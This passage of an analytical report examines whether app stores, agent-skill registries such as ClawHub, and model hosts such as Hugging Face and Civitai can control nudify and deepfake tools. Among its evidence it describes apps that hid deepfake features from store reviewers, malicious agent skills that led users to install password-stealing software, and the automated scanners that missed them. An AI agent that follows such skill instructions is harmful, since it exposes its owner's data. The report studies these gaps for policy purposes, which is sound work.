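The totals count every download of these apps, including those by people who only wanted to edit ordinary photos. They may also include downloads from before an app had any AI features. October's 5.5 billion downloads would be about two for every three people on Earth, which makes sense only if the list includes some hugely popular general-purpose apps. The increase since April is probably due more to the wider search terms than to any growth in nudification.

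Apps made mainly for undressing people can be much smaller. Bodiva, for example, had little more than 10,000 downloads in January. But even if only 1% of the October total came from people who wanted to make fake nudes, that would be 55 million downloads.

The $3.9 billion revenue figure is what nudify apps earned from all their users, and the stores take a cut of up to 30%. Campaigners have sometimes misread it. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, writes that the two companies made $3.9 billion from the apps. Sherman also gives the chatbot Grok as an example of a nudify app, although Grok's own app refused to undress women when the group tested it for the April report.

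For the apps in the January report, the cost and difficulty of checking every AI feature is a more likely reason for Apple and Google's lack of vigilance than this income, which the Tech Transparency Project suggests as a possible reason. A 30% cut of $117 million is about $35 million, split between two companies that each take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### Apps that hid the feature from reviewers

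At the start of November, WIRED reported that the non-profit research group AI Forensics had uncovered a network of more than 400 apps and websites that concealed deepfake tools behind ordinary features. The apps posed as language tutors, pet-photo editors and workout coaches, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*. A remote server controlled whether a user saw the innocent version or the deepfake generator. The researchers could count only the apps that revealed their real function to them. They traced the apps to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited.

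The network's apps were never all in the stores at once. AI Forensics identified 444 apps, of which 27 were still on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store on 11 September, according to 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*. About nine in ten had gone by then or had never reached a store. The stores may have removed many of them, but the network's size suggests that the operators kept replacing lost apps.

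AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reported on 2 November that Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED gave it the web addresses involved. Google had taken down most of the apps in its store before WIRED contacted it, so outsiders weren't the only ones who could find them.

Apple said the apps "complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers later changed the website the apps loaded their content from. If so, more careful review before listing wouldn't have helped much, and Apple would have had to keep the server from recognising any later check.

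However, an app that hides its main feature from the store has to advertise it elsewhere. AI Forensics found more than 84,000 adverts on Meta's platforms since January that matched the network's pattern. Many face-swap apps also advertise outside the stores. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* describes developers who advertise on porn sites and social media but keep their store descriptions tame. Apple and Google could check those adverts for suspicious apps. Meta can also act against the advertisers. It told WIRED that it had taken action against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the network and stopped 209 apps from advertising.

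Apple's October rules cover this kind of concealment. すまほん!!'s *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (2026) explains that Apple will remove the app and expel its developer, and that other apps have used the same trick to turn into gambling sites. Expulsion should be a heavier penalty than losing one app out of 444, as long as Apple can recognise the same people when they open a new account.

### The companies' own figures

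Apple reported that in 2024 it rejected more than 1.9 million of about 7.7 million app submissions and closed about 146,000 developer accounts. Google reported that in the same year it blocked 2.36 million apps that broke its policies and banned 158,000 accounts.

These numbers show that review is more than a formality, but they are weak evidence of how well it catches nudify apps. Stores reject apps for many reasons, including crashes, copied designs and poor handling of personal data. Apple also counts submissions, so a developer who fails three times before passing adds three rejections to the total.

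A count of rejected apps leaves out those that got through. Suppose a store lists 60 nudify apps. If developers submitted 600, review stopped 90% of them, but if they submitted 75, it stopped only 20%. Outsiders can count the 60, but only the store could know how many it rejected, and neither Apple nor Google has published that number for nudify apps. Even the store's records would omit developers who never applied because they expected to be rejected. A rise in rejections is just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that reviewers had improved or that developers were submitting more prohibited apps.

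Even a 90% rejection rate might not protect people very well. The blocking formula depends on the share of users' attempts to get a harmful app that the store refuses, and users can choose any app the store didn't reject. If the store rejects 540 harmful apps but 60 working ones are easy to find, the rejections hardly hinder someone looking for one.

### Screening and removal

App review before listing has let through many apps that a simple test would have caught. A reviewer could have exposed DreamFace in about a minute with a photo and a blunt request. Some apps may have been harmless when they were reviewed, as Apple says of the concealed network, but other developers seem not to have hidden what their apps did.

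Some developers apparently didn't know what their own apps could do. When the researchers asked an iPhone app called Uncensored AI to show a woman topless, it did. Its developer said he used Grok to generate images and "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He then tightened the settings. If a store had asked him beforehand whether his app could make nude images, he might have given an honest but wrong answer.

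There are also signs that screening has some effect. The operators of the concealed network presumably wouldn't have gone to so much trouble if Apple and Google approved everything. In January, the Android version of an app called WonderSnap made a topless video on request, while the iPhone version refused the same prompt. That may be because Apple is stricter, but one app isn't enough evidence to be sure.

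Removal after a complaint works much better. In January, Google took down 31 apps within hours of telling CNBC that it was reviewing them. Google removed 44 apps across the group's three investigations. Apple removed 86 across those investigations and the November case, if none was counted twice. The companies may have made some of the October removals on their own initiative. Pal (2026), in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, reports that Apple also removed several nudify apps in July, after legal action over their presence in its store.

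Complaints can also improve apps. The Polish developer of AI Dress Up, an app with more than 10 million downloads, agreed that it shouldn't produce nude images and updated the Android version the same day. When the researchers retested DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart for the April report, all three had stopped producing the nude images they had made in January but still produced bikini pictures. Such an update can also reach people who already have the app.

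But someone has to find the apps first, and in most of these cases it was a small non-profit or a journalist. The apps can gain users for months before that happens. A regulator that relies on a central store can therefore expect quick results from naming an app, but much less from a general duty to keep such apps out.

It could narrow this gap by doing its own testing. The October searches could have returned at most 285 apps for one Apple account and one Google account, few enough for a small team to test regularly. The stores could do the same, so their failure to catch the apps that hid nothing is hard to excuse. Finding the concealed network took more skill, because the researchers had to analyse an app's code and trace connections between websites.

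### How far nudify apps represent other AI risks

Nudify apps are in some ways an easy case for reviewers. Both stores clearly ban them, and a reviewer can test an app with one photo and see whether it breaks the rules. It takes longer to test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm after weeks of conversation, or helps with malicious code if the user words the request cleverly. Even the Tech Transparency Project didn't hold conversations with the companion chatbots it came across in April. Central review may well catch these harms less often than it catches nudify apps.

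Central review should do better with conditions a reviewer can check on the screen, such as whether an app has an age check or a button for reporting offensive images. Developers also have less reason to hide the lack of a button than to hide a feature that earns them money.

Reviewers also miss other kinds of prohibited apps. AppleInsider's *Apple pulls fake Meta Ads Manager apps, but ignores the larger pattern* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Apple removed more than a dozen apps that impersonated Meta's advertising tool, again after an outside investigation. Apple has checked for impostors for years, so the newness of AI can't fully explain why reviewers miss nudify apps.

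Some nudify tools never go through app store review. In a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, more than half said they had used a nudify tool to make at least one image of themselves or someone else. Chad Steel, who led the survey, told Bloomberg that many teenagers already know how to reach these services through messaging apps or websites.

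## Whether users and harmful apps move to less-reviewed sources

Teenagers who reach nudify tools through a website or a messaging app bypass the reviewed stores without using an open repository. The argument that decentralised stores remove the chokepoint depends on open repositories attracting many of the people who want prohibited apps. If hardly anyone uses the repositories to get these apps, a regulator loses little control when the repositories spread.

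Current traffic to less-reviewed sources is an imperfect guide to how many people would move if the main stores became stricter, because people have little reason to look elsewhere while those stores still list what they want. In the earlier example, a store refused 80% of attempts and 60% of the people it turned away went elsewhere, so 48 people in 100 left. If the store refused 20% of attempts, 12 in 100 would leave, even though the people it turned away would be just as likely to go elsewhere.

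### What Google's 99% figure covers

Google says registered apps make up over 99% of Android installs worldwide, as Pogorelec reported in November 2026. Registered apps can come from any source, so this figure doesn't show what share of installs come from outside Google Play. In *Android developer verification*, a June post on Google's developer blog, Forsythe (2026) wrote that registered apps already accounted for "a large majority" of installs from other sources.

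Let *x* be the share of installs that come from outside Google Play, and *g* the share of those installs that are of registered apps. If every install from Google Play counts as registered, the unregistered share of all installs is *x*(1 − *g*), which Google puts below 1%. Then *x* must be below 5% if *g* is 80%, but could be almost 20% if *g* is 95%. Google's figure is therefore compatible with quite heavy use of other stores.

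The 99% figure is also a poor measure of safety, because registration involves no review of what an app does. Google registers most Google Play apps automatically once it has verified their developers. The nudify apps that researchers found on Google Play in 2026 were therefore probably registered.

### Installs and unwanted apps by source

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) measured where Android users got their apps. It used anonymised records from June to September 2019, covering 12 million devices on which people had installed a security company's antivirus program. Android normally records which program installed each app, so the researchers could distinguish apps installed through Google Play from those installed through a browser. They counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, a category that included aggressive advertising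 software as well as malware.

Google Play accounted for 87% of installs, other app markets for 5.7% and web downloads for less than 0.1%. The rest came through other routes, such as preloading by phone makers. Of the apps installed from Google Play, 0.6% were unwanted, compared with 3.2% from other markets and 3.8% from the web. Google Play still delivered 67% of all unwanted installs because it accounted for so many installs overall.

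The fivefold gap between Google Play and other markets seems to come from counting apps rather than installs. Other markets had 5.7% of installs and 10.4% of unwanted installs. Given Google Play's shares of each, an install from another market was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play.

These figures are seven years old, and people who install antivirus programs may be more careful than most. The unwanted-app rates don't apply to nudify apps, which antivirus engines don't screen for. The install shares are more useful because they suggest that few people downloaded apps from the web when Google Play had what they needed, though someone looking for a banned app may behave differently.

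Restored backups accounted for another 4.8% of unwanted installs, since people who copied their apps to a new phone could copy the unwanted ones too. A delisted nudify app might reach its owner's next Android phone the same way, without any alternative store.

### Google's claim about sideloaded malware

Google has reported a much larger gap. In *Android developer verification*, the March post that opened registration to all developers, Forsythe (2026) wrote that Google had found "over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play". Google had reasons to choose a striking figure, since it was defending a programme that many developers opposed and it earns commission on Google Play sales.

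The post doesn't define malware or sideloaded sources, or specify whether Google compared the number of malicious apps or how often people installed them. A count of files could be very misleading, because a malware author can release thousands of slightly different copies. In the data Kotzias and colleagues used, the client for one alternative market appeared in 17,466 versions, possibly to avoid detection.

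If Google meant a rate per install, riskier sources could account for much of the harm even with a small share of installs. When a share *s* of installs comes from sources *k* times as risky as the rest, those sources deliver *sk* ÷ (*sk* + 1 − *s*) of the malicious installs. The table compares Google's ratio with the 2019 ratio of 2.4.

| Share of installs from the riskier sources | Share of malicious installs if 2.4 times as risky | Share of malicious installs if 90 times as risky |
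|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 48% |
| 5% | 11% | 83% |
| 10% | 21% | 91% |

The two ratios measure different things because the 2019 study included advertising software, which Google may have left out. The gap could well be wider for malware alone. Neither ratio isolates nudify apps, so a regulator would need a separate one for them.

### How much alternative stores differ

The averages hide large differences between stores. In 2019, Amazon's and Vivo's stores were almost as safe as Google Play, while users of some other leading markets were up to 19 times as likely to encounter an unwanted app.

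China has the most experience with many competing stores, because Google Play has been largely unavailable there since about 2010. *Beyond Google Play* (2018) compared more than 6 million apps from Google Play and 16 Chinese markets. Google Play did better on malware, on fake and cloned apps, and on apps that asked for more permissions than they needed. However, Chinese users hadn't left Google Play to find something it prohibited, so the comparison is evidence about the quality of stores, not about whether users and harmful apps move to less-reviewed ones. The study also predates China's licensing rules for generative AI.

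The same study found that 57% of developers on Google Play had no app in any of the 16 Chinese markets. Language and regulation probably explain much of this, but the figure still suggests that moving to another store takes some effort, even for lawful developers.

Outside China, alternative stores are small by comparison. Aptoide's 25 million monthly users would be 1% of the 2.5 billion active Android devices that Kotzias and colleagues cited in 2020. F-Droid doesn't track its users, so it has no equivalent figure.

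Using another store doesn't always mean using a less-reviewed source. On European iPhones, apps from other marketplaces still have to pass Apple's notarisation. Grush (2026), in *I downloaded the first third-party app store from Google Play*, found that Aptoide Games offered nearly every game he could think of, but that many came from Google's own catalogue and only a small share of its apps were exclusive.

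Grush also describes stricter terms for such stores than earlier accounts did. They must follow most of Google Play's policies, and no more than 2% of the apps Google audits may break its content rules. If Google enforces these terms for the apps a store adds itself, Google's ban on nudify apps would apply to those apps too.

### Add-ons for AI agents

Add-ons for AI agents provide a closer test for AI. These agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on a computer. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, can run commands, change files and use the owner's online accounts. Users extend it with skills, which are small packages containing a file of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, that tell the agent how to do something new.

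According to VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, most users get their skills from a public registry called ClawHub, although they can also load them from their own computers. Even users who can choose any source thus gather at the most convenient one. ClawHub has an operator that can delete skills, so it resembles Aptoide's user-run stores more than F-Droid's independent repositories. It is a good test of what happens when a popular source reviews almost nothing.

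In early 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only the instruction file and an account more than a week old. Koi, a security company, audited all 2,857 skills then on the site. Its *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that 341 were malicious, and that 335 of those seemed to belong to a single campaign. They posed as tools such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers, and mostly told users to install an extra program that stole passwords and other private data. Koi sells protection against this kind of attack, but it published the names of the skills, so others could check its findings.

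Other researchers got very different totals. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the security firm Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts by 5 February, and one of those accounts had published 677. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, studied two other registries, which mainly index skills from public code repositories and don't vet them centrally. They searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, then ran the 4,287 matches in isolated environments containing fake passwords. After reviewing the results by hand, they confirmed 157 as malicious.

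| Study | Registry | Date | Skills | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub | About 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi | ClawHub | 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | 8% |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

Part of the difference is due to definitions, since Liu and colleagues counted only skills they had confirmed through testing and may have missed some that matched none of their patterns. ClawHub was also under attack when Koi examined it. The rate of malicious skills in registries without central review evidently varies, and depends heavily on whether a determined attacker has targeted the registry.

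In both studies, a few publishers were responsible for most of the malicious skills. One actor had produced 54% of those that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Limiting each new ClawHub account to ten skills might therefore have achieved a lot, since the attackers that Antiy traced would have needed at least 119 accounts instead of 12. An identity check alone might have done less, because 12 borrowed identities aren't very hard to find.

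These skills harmed the people who installed them, whereas a nudify app mostly harms the people in the pictures. Attackers had to trick their victims, so they went where the victims already were. Someone who wants a nudify app will search for it, so an obscure source is more useful to the app's developer than to a password thief.

### The checks ClawHub added

In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub. The system packs a skill's files together, computes the package's hash and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If there is no earlier analysis, a language model reads the instructions and scripts and describes what they do. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily.

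OpenClaw called this "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in plain English may not match any known virus. Like Aptoide's checks, the announced checks look for dangers to the user, not for skills that make fake nude images.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Another company, JFrog, had publicly exposed one of them in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May. A second skill gave financial advice using a list of products on its publisher's server, so the publisher could change the advice after people had installed the skill. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its findings don't show how far the proportion of malicious skills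 had fallen since February. On 1 June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help with screening.

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested how well automated scanning works. By late June, ClawHub was displaying verdicts from three scanners, including VirusTotal. All three had given a definite verdict on 61,990 skills. At least one had flagged 24,148 of these, but all three had flagged only 446.

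Two annotators with experience in software security then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The best scanner, which used a language model, caught about 61% of the skills the annotators thought a human should examine. VirusTotal caught 25%, and the third scanner caught 22%. The annotators flagged any definite concern, including ones much less serious than malware. The 180 skills came from a pool of only 276, all with files unchanged since March, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

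ClawHub listed 65,175 skills in June, almost twice as many as in March. If a human reviewer spent ten minutes on each, checking them all once would take nearly 11,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. That would be expensive for an open-source project but manageable for a large company.

By Xiong and Zhang's figures, one person would need about seven months to review the most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills, which account for 47% of downloads. Some attackers had inflated their download counts to appear above legitimate skills, which would have caused their skills to be reviewed sooner. The skills behind the other 53% of downloads would go unreviewed, and user feedback wouldn't fill that gap, since 78% of skills had no stars or comments.

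### Where removed apps go next

Some publishers return to the source that removed them. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills in an old copy of ClawHub's data, describes bad actors republishing the same skill under a new name or a different author. In May, Unit 42 found two skills that used the same method as February's main campaign but connected to a new server. One had passed ClawHub's automated audit.

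A network of more than 400 concealed deepfake apps and websites apparently replaced its apps as Apple and Google removed them. A developer whose customers mostly use the main store gains more from a new account there than from a listing in a repository that few people have added.

Better review would push more developers out and make it harder for them to return, but many would probably choose the web over an open repository. A nudify website works on both iPhones and Android phones and requires no installation. A repository reaches only the Android users who have added it, and from 2027 Google's 24-hour wait will also apply to unregistered apps.

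If so, *m*, the share of attempts that leave the store, could be large even though open repositories receive very few of those attempts. A regulator could then close every repository and hardly reduce the number of people making fake nude images.

A regulator could test whether harmful apps move to less-reviewed sources after the next round of removals. It would record each removed app's signing key and the address of the server it uses, then search for both every week in Aptoide's catalogue, in F-Droid repositories and on the web. A matching key would link a new listing to the old app, and a matching server address might do so even if the developer had changed the key. To find out how many users followed, the regulator would need to survey people who had looked for the app and failed to get it from the main store.

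## Whether model hosts can enforce conditions on weights

Model hosts such as Hugging Face and Civitai can delete a model so that nobody can download it from them, much as Apple can delist an app. If app stores can't control weights, these hosts are the obvious place for a regulator to try next.

In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) called Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. They studied how Hugging Face, Civitai and the code host GitHub handled disputed models and software, and found that the companies had largely made up their rules as scandals arose.

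### What the hosts removed

In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an existing language model, GPT-J, on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for hate speech. He let the result, GPT-4chan, post more than 30,000 messages on the board and uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered them. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first suggested keeping the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the feature that let visitors try it on the site. Hugging Face eventually blocked access altogether. An employee explained that the staff couldn't find a licence or access check that would limit the model to research.

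A year later Hugging Face removed a model that could make a synthetic Xi Jinping sing, on the grounds that the licence of the software behind it banned political uses. The company at first hid who had asked for the removal, then said it was the rightsholder. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed online, according to 404 Media. GitHub had received a comparable request from the Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the software worldwide. Critics of private gatekeepers could fairly cite the Xi case, since a vague clause in someone else's licence was enough to suppress what may have been satire.

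GitHub's decisions have been just as hard to predict. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images of women, but it kept a popular face-swapping tool whose developers told users not to misuse it. In 2021 it took down code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email servers. Security researchers objected because they use such code to test defences. GitHub then settled on a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware in an active attack. Several copies of DeepNude were on the site in late 2023, even though its rules seemed to prohibit them.

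### Why a model is harder to judge than an image

A moderator can usually tell what an image shows by looking at it, but can't tell what a model contains by looking at its weights, which are a long list of numbers. Some of the model's training data may be recoverable from those numbers. For example, researchers have shown that GPT-J memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also combine scattered facts about a person into a profile that appears nowhere in the data, and the host may not discover this until people start using the model.

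A model is also a tool, so the host has to decide which uses count against the model. Gorwa and Veale describe three possible tests: what the developer intended, what people have actually done with the model, and what it could do.

DeepNude's intended purpose is enough for it to fail. The face-swapping tool passes if the host believes its developers, but fails if the host considers how some people use it. A general image model may be able to make fake nudes even if its purpose is innocent and it has no record of abuse. Removing every model with that ability would also remove many that artists use for lawful work.

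Intention takes the least work to check, of the three, because the host can read the model's name and description, but an uploader can easily disguise it. To judge actual use, the host needs evidence from outside its site. Gorwa and Veale suggest standard "evidence packs" that would specify what a complainant must provide, such as the prompts and settings that produced an illegal image. This would help a small host, which can't investigate every complaint from scratch.

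### What hosts can do short of removal

Hosts often prefer to make a disputed model harder to get. They can require an account, leave the model out of search results, or turn off the button that runs it in a browser. These measures mainly affect casual users, since anyone who can still download the file can run it elsewhere.

Hugging Face also lets developers gate a model, so that users must accept its terms and share their contact details before downloading it. For Meta's language model LLaMA 2, it admitted only people whose email addresses were on a list supplied by Meta. But Hugging Face didn't check whether users' contact details were real, and Gorwa and Veale thought that gating without such checks could amount to "friction theatre".

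Some gated models use a licence that prohibits certain uses. OpenRAIL, a family of such licences, bars people from using a model to predict who will commit crimes, among other things. The share of model pages on Hugging Face with an OpenRAIL licence rose from 0.5% in September 2022 to almost 10% four months later. Terms differ greatly between licences. The licence for Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi, prohibits harm to "living beings", while the licence for Baichuan 2, a Chinese model, requires users to obey Chinese law. A host that promises to enforce every licence has to interpret all these terms, so Gorwa and Veale recommend that hosts recognise only an approved list of licences.

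Automated checks work better on images than on weights. In 2023 Civitai ran every uploaded image through Amazon's image-recognition service, and had a person review new images from any model marked as representing a real person or a minor. But the uploader chose whether to mark the model, and someone with illegal intentions was unlikely to do so.

### How the rules have changed

Since 2023 the three hosts' rules on sexual images and real people have moved in different directions.

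| Host | Rule in 2023 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No sexual content without the consent of the people shown, and no other content published without their consent | Still bans sexual content without consent, but the wider consent rule appears to be gone |
| GitHub | No pornography, and no content associated with sexual exploitation or abuse | Has moved to ban projects designed to make nonconsensual sexual images or disinformation |
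| Civitai | Real people allowed, but not in a "mature or suggestive" context | No models or images of real people, since May 2025 |

GitHub's newer wording applies the test of intention, so it should cover DeepNude but probably not a general face-swapping tool. When GitHub published the draft, one user asked whether an assistant that could copy a person's face and voice would count as a deepfake tool, and who would decide.

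Hugging Face's wider consent rule may have kept some models that imitate real people off the site while it lasted. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined variants of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, in late 2024. About 4% of those on Hugging Face imitated a real person, compared with 18% on Civitai. The rule may not explain much of the difference, because Civitai also attracts more people who make images as a hobby. Hugging Face hosted nearly 200 models that imitated real people despite the rule, which suggests that the company mostly waited for complaints.

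### Models that run on the host's own computers

As well as storing files, Hugging Face runs a service called Spaces, which lets developers put a model behind a web page so that visitors can use it without downloading anything. Hugging Face provides the computers, so it has much the same power over a Space as the operator of a remote model has over its server. It can shut the Space down, and visitors are not left with a copy of the model.

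Hugging Face has made little use of its power to enforce conditions against fake nudes. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the image-editing models behind the platform's highest-ranked Spaces, giving each an AI-generated photo of a clothed woman and the prompt "Same pose, same face, but topless". Seven of the top nine produced a topless image.

The researchers also set up their own Spaces to see what visitors would request. They didn't advertise these Spaces as sexual, but 73% of the requests were sexual, and 83% of those, or about 61% of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The result applies only to the researchers' own Spaces, but it suggests that this use is not rare.

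Two days after the findings came out, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Delangue to ask what Hugging Face would do. According to her letter for the Joint Economic Committee (2026), AI Forensics had also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces. Only 3% showed signs of checking the images they produced, and none checked users' prompts or photos. Hugging Face had reportedly admitted a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards, but said filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible.

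On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make these images. The prototype doesn't quite refute Hugging Face, because testing a Space is a different task from filtering every request. A universal filter would have to work with every developer's code, but to test a Space, Hugging Face would only need to submit a photo and examine the result. Some developers might learn to recognise the test, as the makers of the concealed nudify apps apparently did with Apple's reviewers. But the developers of the top-ranked models hid nothing, so even a crude test would have caught most of those models.

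Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, argued that the European Union's ban on nudify apps, then close to adoption, would miss tools like these because they don't need to be apps. That would be true of a ban that covered only app stores. To a visitor, though, a Space that undresses people is little different from a nudify website, and Hugging Face can remove it just as completely.

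### How payment companies changed Civitai

Hugging Face could act against Spaces but has been slow to do so. Civitai did much more, once it risked losing its income.

By the end of 2024, Civitai was the main public source of models that imitate real people. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models with the site's "Celebrity" tag, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 33,804 adapters of real people, about 15% of all adapters on the site. Their data included Civitai's own flag for such models. The two counts are close enough to be fairly reliable.

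Neither count measures how many people used the models to make sexual images. However, uploaders had tagged almost 5,000 of the celebrity models "sexy", and 97 of the 100 most downloaded imitated women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Civitai's rules had done little to stop this. They prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but allowed a model to stay if the sample images on its page were modest. Users could then download the model and make whatever they liked on their own computers.

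In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, stopped people earning money from content based on real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. This didn't satisfy its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that card payments were due to stop on 23 May, after which users wouldn't be able to buy the site's currency or start new memberships.

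On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. In *Policy Update* (2025), it told users that it had to do this within the week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. The ban applied even to images suitable for children, so it covered harmless portraits and political satire. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. But the payment companies set the deadline, which probably explains why Civitai acted so suddenly.

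Civitai blocked visitors from the UK at the end of 24 July 2025, saying it couldn't feasibly comply with the UK's Online Safety Act. In a notice that a user copied into the forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, the company cited the Act's requirements for biometric age checks and complex risk assessments, along with personal liability for staff. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023.

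Ofcom, which enforces the Act, says that services may block the UK instead of protecting British users, though it acknowledges that people can get round a block with a VPN. Other services have blocked the UK, as Civitai did. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that Ofcom opened an enforcement programme aimed at adult and messaging services in September 2026, and that several of the services Ofcom contacted have blocked UK users.

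The payment companies' demand led to models being removed for users everywhere, while the British law cut British users off from the whole site, including models of landscapes and cartoon characters. Neither precisely targeted fake nudes. A regulator might have preferred a rule that removed only sexualised models of real people, but Civitai would have had to judge tens of thousands of models one by one. It could apply a complete ban much faster because many of the models already had a tag or a flag.

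### Where the removed models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to save their work before deleting it, and some users had already begun to organise. They copied models of real people to Hugging Face, using software that could transfer them in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of these models there, out of at least 50,000 that Civitai had deleted.

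About one in ten of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on Hugging Face. The true share is higher, because hundreds of people were still finding and sharing models when 404 Media reported this, and others had gone to different sites. Many users moved to the host Tensor.Art, but payment companies soon pressed it to restrict celebrity models too. Hugging Face sells computing services to businesses, so it is probably less vulnerable to pressure from card processors than a site that depends on hobbyists' memberships.

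The archivists hid the models by giving them names like "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. On a separate website, users could enter a model's old name, old address or SHA-256 hash and get a link to the copy on Hugging Face.

That index also shows how Hugging Face could have found them. Uploaders can normally evade a list of banned hashes by altering their files, but the archivists were trying to preserve exact copies, and Wagner and Cetinic had a spreadsheet with the hashes of all the deleted models. Hugging Face could have compared those hashes with the files on its own servers. Uploaders would probably have started altering files in response, which would have made their archive harder to search by hash.

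Hugging Face seems to have waited for others to find models that make deepfake porn. After Transformer sent it links to the models identified in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, it removed some but not all of them.

### What a takedown achieves

A takedown removes the copy that is easiest to find but doesn't affect copies on people's computers, other websites or peer-to-peer networks. Civitai even promised paying users of its Vault feature, launched in 2024, that they would keep access to a saved model after it disappeared from its own site.

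Whether a deleted model comes back depends heavily on how many people have it. Suppose *n* people downloaded it, and each independently has a probability *p* of keeping the file and sharing it again. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The average celebrity model on Civitai had about 433 downloads. The table compares it with an obscure add-on and a major release, using illustrative values of *p*.

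| People with a copy | Chance of return if 1 in 1,000 shares it | Chance of return if 1 in 100 shares it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 433 | 35% | 99% |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

People don't act independently when they organise an archive. One person with a batch uploader can bring back hundreds of obscure models that nobody else would have bothered with. Even so, prompt removal matters for a niche add-on. A host has a fair chance of getting rid of the add-on if it deletes it after 20 downloads, but may not if it waits a year.

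Removing a model matters less if someone can easily make it again. Hawkins and colleagues found tutorials for training an adapter from as few as 20 photos in about 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A stalker with 20 photos of an ex-partner could do this at home and never upload the result. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes people learning to make such images privately as the legal consequences of sharing them increase.

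Hosts could also act against the people who upload these models. The celebrity models on Civitai came from 2,804 accounts. Half of those accounts had uploaded only one model each, while the other half had uploaded about 96% of the total, including 975 from one user. Banning repeat uploaders would have reduced the supply considerably, at least until they opened new accounts.

None of this works for a major open-weight release, because many people copy it within hours. In late 2024 the most popular version of Flux had 1.2 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, or roughly 1,700 an hour. Some of these downloads were automated or repeated, but if only one in a hundred went to a new person, a 24-hour delay would still put the weights on about 400 more computers.

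In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone soon put them on BitTorrent, a system in which users send each other pieces of a file. Meta had no central copy to delete, and the file stayed available as long as anyone with a complete copy kept sharing it. A torrent of an obscure adapter may become unavailable when the last person sharing it switches off their computer, but a famous model will rarely run out of people willing to share it.

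Developers have also tried to build hosts that nobody can moderate. Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer system launched in 2023 to make models resistant to censorship, is the closest equivalent for weights to a federated app store. Few people have a reason to use such a system as long as Hugging Face carries almost everything they want, but more would if Hugging Face adopted stricter rules.

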